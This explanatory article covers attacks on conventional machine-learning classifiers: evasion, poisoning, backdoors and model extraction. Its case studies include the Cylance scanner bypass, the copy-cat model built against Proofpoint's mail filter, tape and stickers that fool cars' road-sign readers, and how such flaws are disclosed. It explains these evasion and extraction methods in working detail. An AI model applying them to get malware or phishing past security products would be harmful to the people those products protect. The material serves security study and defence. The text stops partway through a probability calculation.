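# Securing conventional machine-learning systems, and what secrecy rules let researchers publish

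## Conventional machine-learning systems and how they are attacked

A conventional machine-learning system is a product or device built on a model that its developers trained for one narrow task, such as detecting malware or recognising road signs, rather than on a large language model. It converts an input, such as a file, an email or a camera frame, into a list of numbers called features, and returns a label or a score. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make such models fail and how developers can defend them. By 2004 researchers had shown how to craft messages that evade the linear classifiers in spam filters, and attacks on image-recognition networks followed about a decade later.

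A malware scanner computes features from a program file, such as its size and the system functions it imports, and combines them into a score. If the score is above some threshold, the antivirus software blocks the file. A mail filter scores messages in much the same way. A road-sign reader finds signs in the picture from a car's forward camera and sends the speed limit to the dashboard or the cruise control. A target detector on a military drone draws boxes around vehicles in aerial video and gives each box a class and a confidence. These systems have little in common technically, but in each case someone may benefit from a wrong answer: the malware author, the spammer, the vandal who puts tape on a road sign, or the tank crew the drone is filming.

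### Classifiers and language models

The models inside all four are usually discriminative: they only assign an input to a class or give it a score. Each possible input corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Training places a boundary in that space, meant to separate malicious files from harmless ones, and the model classifies a new file by which side it falls on. The model doesn't need to represent what malware is, and a purely discriminative scanner could not produce an example of it. Logistic regression, support vector machines and the convolutional networks common in image recognition are all discriminative.

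A large language model is generative, meaning it produces text, piece by piece, in reply to the text it receives. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of a reference report (AI 100-2) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore divides the field into attacks on predictive AI and attacks on generative AI. According to the report, predictive systems still made up the majority of industrial applications. The two categories overlap somewhat because a company can use a language model as a classifier, for instance to sort customer reviews into happy and unhappy ones.

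Two kinds of attack on language models have no real counterpart in conventional systems. The first is prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that the model will read later. A road-sign reader takes no instructions. The second is what NIST calls misuse, in which the attacker aims to unlock abilities that a model may have but its developer has tried to restrict. A spam filter has no such abilities. Its attackers want to make it assign a wrong label, learn more about how it assigns labels, or sometimes just make it useless. Other attacks, such as tampering with training data and copying a model through its answers, work on both kinds of system with modest changes.

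### Four kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive systems by the stage at which they happen (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The three goals are breaking the service, forcing wrong answers, and extracting private information about the model or its training data. They list six capabilities, ranging from control of the training data to only being able to send the model queries.

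**Evasion** is a change to a trained model's input that makes the model give the wrong answer. In a common example, a model read a visually altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a notice from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), repeats this example. An adversarial patch is a pattern that the attacker prints and places in the scene. Eyeglass frames with a printed pattern have fooled face recognition in the same way.

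Researchers often compute such changes with calculus, but people who attack real products often use simpler methods, which also count as evasion. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images on the page, and none of the examples showed signs of mathematical optimisation. In a cruder attack, a New Jersey man in a US unemployment-fraud case used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition check.

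**Poisoning** is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Around 2016, for example, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to train its spam classifier to let later malicious mail through. Poisoning can also be used to make a model unusable. In a 2008 experiment, researchers added messages to a spam filter's training set that were labeled as spam but full of words from legitimate mail. The filter then began to flag legitimate mail, and users switch off a filter that does this often enough.

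Poisoning often requires an insider, but an outsider can poison a product that keeps retraining on whatever the public sends in. Malware classifiers commonly learn from files that anyone may upload to a sharing service and that antivirus engines then label, so an attacker can contribute training examples without changing the labels. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning. In an attack like this on the VirusTotal service, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family, which led to misclassification of that family.

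**A trojan**, also called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced the idea for image classifiers, researchers stamped a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. NIST treats this as a form of poisoning, though an attacker with access to the model's parameters or training code can plant a trojan without poisoned data. A trojan's patch can look like an adversarial patch, but it works only if someone has planted the trojan beforehand, whereas an adversarial patch exploits a weakness left by training that nobody tampered with.

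The trigger has to be rare in normal use. On clean images, a trojaned model can perform about as well as an untouched one, so it will pass an ordinary acceptance test. Detecting trojans is hard enough that the US government set up a research programme, TrojAI, to work on it.

In **model extraction**, an attacker sends many inputs to a model, such as a paid online classifier, records the outputs and trains a copy on them. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that exact extraction is impossible, and a result that obtaining even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally intractable in the general case. A rough copy is often enough, because the attacker's goal is seldom the copy itself. Researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection by training an imitation of its model and using what they learned from it against the real product.

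### What the attacker knows

That last example depends on access level, meaning how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the parameters, the training data and any defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs. Grey-box attacks fall anywhere between these, as when an attacker knows which features a scanner computes but not how it weighs them.

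Few real attackers start with white-box access, but researchers assume it because it approximates the worst case, and a defence that holds there should hold against weaker attackers. Black-box attacks are closer to an outsider's position, and their difficulty depends on what the product reveals. If it returns a confidence score, the attacker can make small changes to the input and keep those that move the score the right way. When the product returns only a verdict, the attacker has to search for the point where "malicious" turns into "clean", but recent methods still typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

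Other attacks need hardly any queries. An input crafted to fool one model often fools others trained for the same task, even when their designs differ, so an attacker can build a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to craft such inputs, and then try them on the target. Keeping a model file secret therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. For the same reason, a published attack on one product can reveal weaknesses in its competitors, which is partly why publication is a delicate matter.

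### Why small changes add up

It is not obvious why evasion should be possible at all with changes too small for a person to care about. The simplest case is a linear filter. It multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds the products and adds a constant b:

score = w·x + b

Suppose that a positive score means "block". The attacker may move each feature by at most ε. Lowering a feature with a positive weight lowers the score, and so does raising a feature with a negative weight. The attacker's best choice is therefore to move every feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight. Each move takes ε|w| off the score, so that in total

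new score = old score − ε × (sum of |w|)

If a model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of size 0.02, and ε = 0.05, then the sum of |w| is 20 and the score shifts by 0.05 × 20 = 1.0. A message that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2 and goes through, although each feature contributed only 0.001 to the shift. With ten features, the same attack would have moved the score by only 0.01, and the message would still have been blocked.

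The smallest ε that reaches the boundary is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.8 / 20 = 0.04. A formula in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses twice that step, which in this example moves the score from 0.8 to −0.8, the same distance on the other side of the boundary.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every feature moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.03 (0.001 times the square root of 1,000). Flipping the verdict would take a shift of about 25 standard deviations. A developer could therefore test inputs with random noise for years without seeing the failure that an attacker finds in one step.

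The example assumes that the attacker can change all 1,000 features, which makes the attack easier. A malware author can pad a file with extra bytes but cannot remove the code that does the damage. If only 100 of the features can change, the sum over those is 2, and flipping the same verdict takes ε = 0.4, a much larger change per feature. Much of the work on evading malware and network-intrusion detectors concerns this restriction.

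In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave in a nearly linear way over short distances, so many small changes add up as they do in a linear filter. They attributed this behavior partly to designers choosing components that make networks easy to train. Researchers had previously suspected that extreme nonlinearity caused the vulnerability. The method for attacking a linear filter also works on a network. The attacker computes the gradient, whose sign shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the error, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction.

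A logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images. When the researchers changed each pixel's brightness by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, it misclassified 99%, although people could still read the digits easily. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of images altered in the same way.

The linear account is now mainly of historical interest and is not settled theory. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described it as "currently generally accepted" while proposing a different explanation. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possibility, that models rely on features that help predict the label but do not match anything people perceive. The arithmetic of the linear filter holds whichever explanation is right about deep networks.

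### Good test results and determined opponents

Developers measure a classifier on test data, which they draw from the same source as the training data but hold back from training. The result estimates how often the model errs on naturally occurring inputs, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that the model gets wrong. A model that errs on one file in a thousand still has many such inputs, and its average error rate has no bearing on how long the search takes. Once a malware author has a file that the classifier misses, the author can send it to everybody. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers with excellent test results to a "Potemkin village" because they are convincing on natural data but are exposed as a front by inputs that rarely occur.

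Improving a model's accuracy further may not protect it from small changes to its inputs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a simple artificial dataset with many dimensions. They proved a bound, which applies to any model, linking the error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest misclassified one. On that dataset, even a small error rate makes a model vulnerable to small changes. It is unclear how far this result extends to photographs or program files, and the paper presents it as a starting point for work on real data.

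Training on noisy inputs does not help much either, for the reason the coin-toss arithmetic suggests. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit network on images with random noise, the altered images still fooled it 86% to 90% of the time. Training on the altered images with their correct labels cut the figure to 17.9%. This method, adversarial training, remains one of the few defences that have held up, but it takes more computing time and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on clean data. Many other defences failed quickly against attacks designed specifically for them, and one team broke 13 published defences in one study. A vendor's detection rate on last year's malware is therefore weak evidence of how well the product will work against an opponent who has bought a copy.

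### The model and the system around it

Nearly all the numbers above come from attacks on a model file, in which the researcher sets every input value exactly and reads the output. A deployed system has more parts. A sensor records the scene, a data pipeline crops, compresses and rescales the recording, the model scores the result, and downstream software decides what to do with the score, perhaps with a person at the end.

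Each of these parts can make an attack fail. A change of a few brightness levels per pixel may not survive a camera lens or rain, so stickers on a road sign have to work from many distances and angles and in different light. A detector that searches the whole frame for objects is harder to fool than a classifier given one cropped sign, because it examines many overlapping boxes at different scales and the attacker has to fool every box that matters. A car might also compare the camera's reading with its map. In the phishing case, pages that left the model uncertain went to human analysts, so an attack that only lowered the model's confidence would have sent the page to someone likely to recognise it.

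The same parts also give an attacker ways in that do not involve the model's mathematics. Someone who can write to the server that distributes model updates does not need adversarial examples. An attacker could also exploit an allow-list in the downstream software, crash a parser with a malformed file, or blind a sensor with a bright light. Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks on the statistical side and leave most of these other attacks to traditional cybersecurity, but they point to studies of real incidents which suggest that defenders do best to consider the whole attack surface. A 99% success rate against a model file therefore cannot be used to predict the success rate against the product, and a product could be easy to defeat even if its model withstood every attack in the laboratory.

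The gap between laboratory and field is especially wide for military systems. In describing *SABER*, its programme to build a red team (a group authorised to act as the adversary to find weaknesses) for battlefield AI, DARPA says that researchers usually test these attacks under "relatively pristine control". According to DARPA, nobody has practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, and the security risks of fielded systems remain "largely unknown". This lack of evidence doesn't show whether those systems are secure or vulnerable.

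Filling the gap means testing real products and weapons, which raises the question of who may publish the results. The owners of a vulnerable system need the details to repair it, but an attacker could use the same details. When defence or intelligence agencies fund the work, the answer depends largely on government rules about classified and other controlled information.

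## A malware scanner and a mail filter defeated by outside researchers

In 2019 two small teams of security researchers defeated machine-learning products that companies already relied on, and published their methods. Skylight Cyber, a firm in Sydney, took apart a malware scanner made by Cylance, which belonged to BlackBerry, and got malware past it after studying its model directly. Nick Landers and Will Pearce of Silent Break Security had no access to the model behind Proofpoint's mail filter, so they trained an imitation of it on leaked scores and worked out how to write emails that the filter would score as safe.

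### Cylance's malware scanner

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the scanner worked. The software extracted properties from a program file, such as its text and number of sections, and turned them into 7,000 features. A neural network converted these into 256 numbers, then another 256, and finally one score between −1 (malicious) and 1 (harmless). The product's log showed this score multiplied by 1,000. A second mechanism compared the file with a few dozen known families of programs and allowed or blocked close matches regardless of the score.

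The researchers could see all of this because the model came with the product and ran on the customer's own machine. Cylance had encrypted the model and obscured the code, but the software had to be able to read its own model. The team, who by their own account were not AI experts, wrote a small program that called the product's scoring function. They could then score any file they liked and follow the calculation, which in effect gave them the white-box access Cylance had tried to prevent.

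Most of the 7,000 features were hard to change without breaking the malware, but many depended on the text a file contained, and extra text can be added to a program without affecting what it does. Skylight used the override list to decide which text to try. One entry was a popular online game. Skylight guessed that Cylance had once flagged the game by mistake, made an exception for it and later retrained the network to recognise such files as harmless. The network might then have learned to treat the game's text as strong evidence that a file was harmless.

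Skylight's researchers bought the game and added text from it to a version of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. The scanner's score for the tool rose from −852 to 999. The attack on the linear filter described earlier changes every feature slightly, whereas Skylight changed only the features it could change easily. The changes didn't need to be small, because nobody looks at a program file to check that it still looks normal.

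The method worked on all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and on 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%) in a second test. The team also ran some altered hacking tools on machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped them. SC Media reported that Cylance disputed the term "universal bypass", and the scanner still caught 44 of the 384 files. The company said in a blog post, quoted by TechBeacon's *When machine learning is hacked*, that the model went wrong only "in limited circumstances".

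Cylance's own tests found a 50% success rate for the bypass, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that helps researchers and vendors deal with security flaws. The advisory puts Skylight's rate at about 85% and doesn't explain the difference, but concludes that an attacker would need little effort either way.

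Cylance distributed a patch on 21 July, three days after Skylight's post. The patch added controls to detect tampering with features and a model to detect when some features carry too much weight, and it removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company called the flaw "fully remediated". CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the particular text Skylight had used from working, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left an attacker able to fool the scanner. It based this judgement on similar models for face recognition and driving, not on a test of the patched scanner. On 7 September Skylight reported that its method still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that it had fixed the business edition, but they could not check this claim.

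### Proofpoint's mail filter

Proofpoint Email Protection used an engine called MLX to rate how likely a message was to be spam. The product wrote the engine's scores into the message's header, a block of technical information, so that customers could use the scores in other software. If a message went to an address that didn't exist, the customer's mail system might return it to the sender with the scores still attached. An outsider could therefore send a message to such an address and find out how the filter had rated it.

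Landers and Pearce presented their attack at the DerbyCon security conference on 7 September 2019, coincidentally the day on which Skylight spoke in Sydney. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), the description of their published code, they say that it works by stealing scored data and creating a "copy-cat model". PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a case record from the US non-profit MITRE, gives the steps:

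1. The researchers gathered emails together with the scores that the filter had given them.
2. The header contained several scores, so they used simple correlations to find the one that best reflected the overall rating. It generally ran from 1 to 999, and higher meant safer.
3. They trained a neural network to predict that score from the words in a message, ignoring word order.
4. They searched the copy for influential words. "Asset" and "tyson" went with good scores, "software" and "unsub" with bad ones.
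5. They used what they had learned to write malicious emails, and the real filter gave these better scores.

A rough copy was enough for this, and the researchers could experiment on it without sending any mail.

Scores made the copying much easier than verdicts would have. Suppose a filter calculates a message's score by adding a constant and a weight for each word. If a message scores 400, and 420 with one extra word, that word has a weight of 20. If the filter had reported only "deliver" both times, the sender would have learned only that the word didn't change the decision. For a vocabulary of n words, a sender can solve for the constant and every weight using the exact scores of n + 1 well-chosen messages. A yes-or-no verdict gives the sender at most one bit of information, while a score from 1 to 999 can give almost ten.

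Proofpoint's model was presumably more complicated than this, but the same advantage applies. *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pearce and Severi, 2021) ranks a bare label as useful to an attacker, a label with a score as more useful, and scores for every possible label as most useful. It recommends copying the target's model as the first step in nearly any attack.

Neither the case record nor Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) gives the number of emails or a success rate, so it is hard to say how well the attack worked in practice. Proofpoint argued that the attack mattered little because MLX detected only spam and played no part in blocking malware, and because the product did not use the copied score, an intermediate value, directly to block spam. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also ran a newer engine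 that adapted to each recipient. It rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low.

The response doesn't mention any change to the model. It advises customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses and, if they wish, to leave the scores out of the header. These settings stop the leak and make a new copy much harder to train, but they don't make the model less sensitive to particular words.

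### Disclosure and CVE numbers

Security researchers customarily publish flaws through coordinated disclosure, a procedure meant to avoid helping attackers. The researcher first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, or asks a coordinator such as CERT/CC to do so. The vendor reproduces the problem, identifies the affected versions and prepares a patch. The two sides agree on a date, often 45 to 90 days away, when the vendor releases the patch and the researcher publishes the details. If the vendor does nothing, the researcher usually publishes after the deadline. A government agency that finds a flaw sometimes keeps it secret for its own use.

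Skylight did not report the flaw privately, so Cylance learned of it on 18 July, the day the post appeared. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for this. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Skylight did at first withhold the name of the game to give Cylance time to fix the problem. In September it published the name and the text, although by its own account the home edition was still vulnerable.

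Once a flaw is public, it usually gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue run by MITRE. Each number identifies one flaw in a particular product or component. Administrators use the numbers to check whether their software has a known flaw and whether they have installed the fix. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds information such as a severity score and a category of weakness.

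The Proofpoint flaw received a CVE number, but the catalogue had no category that fit it well. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) files it under "Incorrect Comparison", a category for code that compares two things wrongly, but none of the public accounts describes a fault of that kind. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* gives the problem type as "n/a". The Cylance flaw, which let malware through, has no CVE number, so an administrator who searched only the CVE list would miss it. It is listed in a separate database of AI flaws, as AVID's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* (2023).

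### A vulnerability note for a whole class of models

In March 2020, CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#425163, which covers every neural-network classifier trained by gradient descent. This standard training method adjusts a network's weights in small steps in the direction that reduces its error. According to the note, attackers can make such a classifier output any label they choose by changing the input only slightly.

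The note doesn't specify ε, and without a value nobody can test a classifier and declare it unaffected. In the linear filter described earlier, for example, a message that scored 0.8 was safe against any change smaller than 0.04 per feature.

Other parts of the note fit the format just as badly. A typical note lists a product, the affected versions and a patch. This one lists no vendors, and CERT/CC notified none, because the flaw is in a method that much of the industry uses. Its severity score is 0 only because the fields behind the score are blank. An attack can take from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. Customers often can't tell whether the note applies to them, since vendors seldom reveal which algorithms their products use. A private reporting period would have been pointless, as researchers had been publishing such attacks for more than five years.

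CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training and several layers of defence around the model.

### Patching and retraining

Correcting a faulty line of code stops the attacks that depended on it, but a trained model has no such line to correct. The vendor can retrain the model, which changes all its weights, but the new model learns the same task from similar data and may have much the same weaknesses.

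*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Gmail's malware detection. A small neural network called Magika helps identify each attachment's file type, so that Gmail can send it to the right specialised scanner instead of running every scanner on every attachment. Google had released Magika publicly and used an identical copy in Gmail, so the researchers, most of them at Google, had white-box access. They adapted a search method devised for attacking language models. They made Magika misidentify 90% of files by changing 13 bytes in each, without affecting how the files worked.

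They then tested whether retraining would help by training a new version from a different random starting point. When the attacker had only a substitute model and could change ten bytes, the success rate fell to 35%. It rose again when the attacker trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, and with enough substitutes it approached the rate of a direct attack. Retraining therefore made the attack more work but didn't prevent it. A defence that the team developed did better, limiting a well-resourced attacker to a 20% success rate even with 50 bytes changed, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

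### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that real attackers defeat machine-learning products with simple tactics, and that security staff therefore give little priority to defences against more mathematical attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples.

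The phishing pages described earlier come from the same study. In July 2022 alone, the commercial detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) lists the tricks used in the 100 pages that seemed to be deliberate evasions. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). These are inferences from how the pages looked, since nobody could ask the phishers what they intended.

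Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners, who submitted last, needed 320 queries, and the third-placed team, which submitted first, needed 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Research papers commonly measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the hours people spend on it.

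The paper's title claims more than the evidence can establish, as its authors acknowledged. In their conference slides, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". A defender who finds a missed file usually can't tell how its author designed it, and a successful evasion may never be discovered. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network-intrusion detectors, still cites the 2022 paper for the absence of real cases, but it repeats the old finding without a new search, so it provides little evidence about the years since.

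The 2026 study also argues that real attackers lack access to the model and cannot easily query it. This is plausible for a detector inside somebody else's network, but anyone could buy Cylance's scanner and take it apart, and anyone could download Magika. Nasr and colleagues agree that attackers generally choose the easiest method, but they think the mathematical attack was easier against Magika because disguising malware by hand is laborious. Their experiments show that criminals could have used this attack, but do not show whether any did.

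### Several layers of defence

Proofpoint replied that fooling one model matters little when the product has other defences. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues more generally that most companies should not pay for attack-resistant models, because such models are less accurate and other changes to the system often reduce the risk more cheaply.

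They support this with a simple cost model. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a resistant model gives up. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that an attack on the resistant model succeeds no more often than the model errs anyway. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even at

z = A × p

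If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, an attack-resistant model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This threshold doesn't account for the computation needed to train the resistant model, which can be 100 to 1,000 times as much.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives

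z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

The acceptable loss rises to about 8.7 percentage points for k = 10 and about 48 for k = 100. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan out of legal reach, and that a resistant model may then be worthwhile. This could well apply to a malware scanner, since one missed file can let an intruder into a company's network.

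The evidence on layered defenses is mixed. According to PromptRiskDB, the altered phishing pages got past the model that compared logos, but other components of the product caught them. Apruzzese and colleagues write that Facebook's spam detection has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past all of them. Cylance's product gave its customers less of this protection, since the altered tools ran on machines where it was active.

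Gmail has several layers too, and the Google team had to work around some of them. Fixed rules block certain attachments or send them straight to a particular scanner, whatever Magika reports. The team still delivered a malicious PDF to a second account of its own. This was a single proof of concept. It used a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and some recipients' computers might not have opened it without help. The 90% success rate applies to Magika alone, not to Gmail as a whole.

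The error was more serious because Magika's output helped determine which scanner examined the file next. Layers of defense protect best when they fail independently. If two scanners each miss 10% of malicious files, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If an attacker can reliably get past one of them, that rises to 10%, even though the other scanner works as well as before. An attacker who fools the component that chooses the scanner may get past both.

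## Road-sign recognition in cars on sale

Researchers have published attacks on road-sign readers since at least 2017, but for years they tested most of them on neural networks they had built or downloaded. A team led from the University of California, Irvine (UC Irvine) tried such attacks on four production cars. The attacks worked much less often than on academic models, although some of the cars' functions failed every time.

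### Stickers on a stop sign

The stop sign mentioned earlier, which a model read as a 45 mph speed limit, comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The team built two sign classifiers. One recognised 17 common US signs and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. The other, trained on a German collection of sign images, was 95.7% accurate. The team had replaced the German stop signs in that collection with American ones because they had no German signs to put stickers on.

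The researchers had white-box access to both. Because stickers on a sign have to work from many distances and angles, their method looks for a pattern that does well on average. It chooses the colour changes δ that minimise

λ × size(M·δ) + print error + average of J over many views

M is a mask that confines the changes to chosen areas of the sign, and λ sets the penalty for large changes. The print error grows when the pattern contains colours a printer can't reproduce. J is small when the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, here "speed limit 45". The average covers real photographs from many distances and angles, and copies the researchers cropped, brightened or distorted. To decide where to put the stickers, they first ran the calculation over the whole sign with a penalty that favours few changes, and looked at where the changes clustered.

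They then put the stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. With an abstract black-and-white design, the first classifier labelled the sign "speed limit 45" in all 15 photographs. With stickers that imitated graffiti lettering, it did so in ten. The team also filmed the sign with a smartphone mounted on a car approaching at up to 20 mph, and the abstract design worked in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. With a similar design, the second classifier labelled the sign as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

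Some of these attacks succeeded only narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the first classifier gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The researchers had also cropped every image by hand to match the images used in the calculation. When the cropping was partly random, the attack produced the intended wrong answer 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other. Counting any wrong answer, the rates were 90% and 100%.

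A car's detector works on the uncropped frame. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon followed the stop-sign work as a reply, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a study of a related attack, accepted its finding. In response to the 2017 paper, Eykholt and colleagues said they had set out to fool classifiers and had since extended their method to YOLO, a common detector.

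None of this involved a commercial system, as Fortune's *Researchers show how simple stickers could trick self driving cars* (2017) noted. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* later said the stickers had tricked a self-driving car, but the car in the experiment only carried the phone.

### McAfee's strip of tape

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-reading system. The better-known test is McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the result of 18 months of work at the security company. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.)

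McAfee's researchers began much as the academics had, with a webcam and their own classifier. Their stickers made the classifier read a stop sign as an "added lane" sign and a 35 mph limit as 45. They concentrated on speed limits because cars of the time did not act on stop signs. They then tested the altered signs on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X with cameras from the supplier Mobileye, and the cars read 35 as 85.

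The researchers then removed stickers to see when the error would stop. It persisted even with a single strip of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3. As with the phishing pages described earlier, a crude change was enough to cause the error without carefully calculated stickers.

On these Teslas, a driver could double-tap the cruise-control lever to set the car's speed to the limit the camera had read. In the test, the misreading made the car start accelerating towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. According to *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020), the car accelerated only when the driver switched on the feature and met the altered sign in a particular sequence.

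McAfee followed the usual procedure for coordinated disclosure and told Tesla and Mobileye more than four months before it published. Both companies thanked the researchers, but neither announced plans to fix the existing system, and Tesla said it would not fix it in that generation of hardware. Mobileye said the altered sign could also fool a human driver, and that it did not consider such a trick an attack. It also said that it had designed the camera to assist a driver, and that autonomous cars would also rely on other data, such as crowdsourced maps.

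Mobileye's comparison with human drivers is partly reasonable, since a 3 with a longer middle bar does look more like an 8. McAfee wrote that many people who saw the sign did not notice the tape, but this doesn't establish what number they read. The cruise control used the 85, but even a driver who read the same number might well doubt it on a road where everyone else was doing 35.

McAfee also tested a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera. The tape did not fool it, but McAfee described this testing as very limited. Tesla's newest models no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read signs at all. Steve Povolny, who led the research group, told Beene that it was "quite improbable" anyone would use the trick before cars became truly autonomous. The experiment showed a flaw in one generation of one supplier's camera, but did not establish how many other cars could be fooled.

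### Four production cars

Other teams had tested single vehicles. *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system*, from the University of Maryland, describes one such attack, called FTE, on a brand-new car and a 40 speed-limit sign. But a result from one car could easily be peculiar to that car. Wang, Xie and colleagues carried out the first large-scale comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at a security conference in 2025.

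The researchers tested four car models, which they estimate covered at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. They chose three published attacks: the method of Eykholt and colleagues, FTE, and SIB. Some patterns were meant to hide a real sign, which the researchers call a hiding attack, while an appearing attack makes the car detect a sign where there is none. The tests used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

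The researchers could not see the models inside the cars, so they calculated the patterns using two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns also working on the cars' models. They ran the tests outdoors on sunny afternoons and measured the light so that differences in brightness would not distort the comparison.

Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular car. The same attacks did not work reliably on other cars or other signs, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had reported for academic models. An attacker who knows nothing about a car's software therefore can't count on a published sticker to work on it, but the low average across models doesn't protect the owner of a car on which the sticker works every time.

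Part of the explanation is that a pattern can be fitted too closely to the model the attacker used to calculate it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, measured this for SIB in a computer simulation with 1,000 scenes. SIB made the detector it was optimised for detect a false stop sign 98.6% of the time, but on seven other detectors the rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%. All eight were public research models, and a car's network may differ from them in ways that nobody outside the company knows.

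UC Irvine (2025) announced the study as the first demonstration that stickers on road signs can confuse self-driving vehicles. The announcement overlooks McAfee's test and emphasizes the attacks that worked. The general drop in success rates was less expected, and while looking for its causes, Wang and colleagues found a feature of the cars that earlier work had left out.

### How a car remembers signs

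Commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car no longer needs to react to it, for instance because the car has passed the sign's position. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The design is sensible because a stop sign still applies when a lorry briefly blocks the view.

Because the car stores a sign after a single detection, hiding attacks are harder and appearing attacks are easier. To hide a sign, the attacker has to prevent every detection during the approach, while a false sign has to be detected only once.

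Suppose that the camera takes 20 frames as the car approaches, that the frames are independent, and that the software stores any sign it detects in even one frame. If an attack hides the real sign in each frame with probability h, the chance that it hides the sign throughout is

h^20

For h = 0.9 this is about 0.12. An attack that works in 90% of frames thus fools the car on only 12% of approaches. If an attack makes a false sign appear in each frame with probability a, the chance that the car detects it at least once is

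1 − (1 − a)^20

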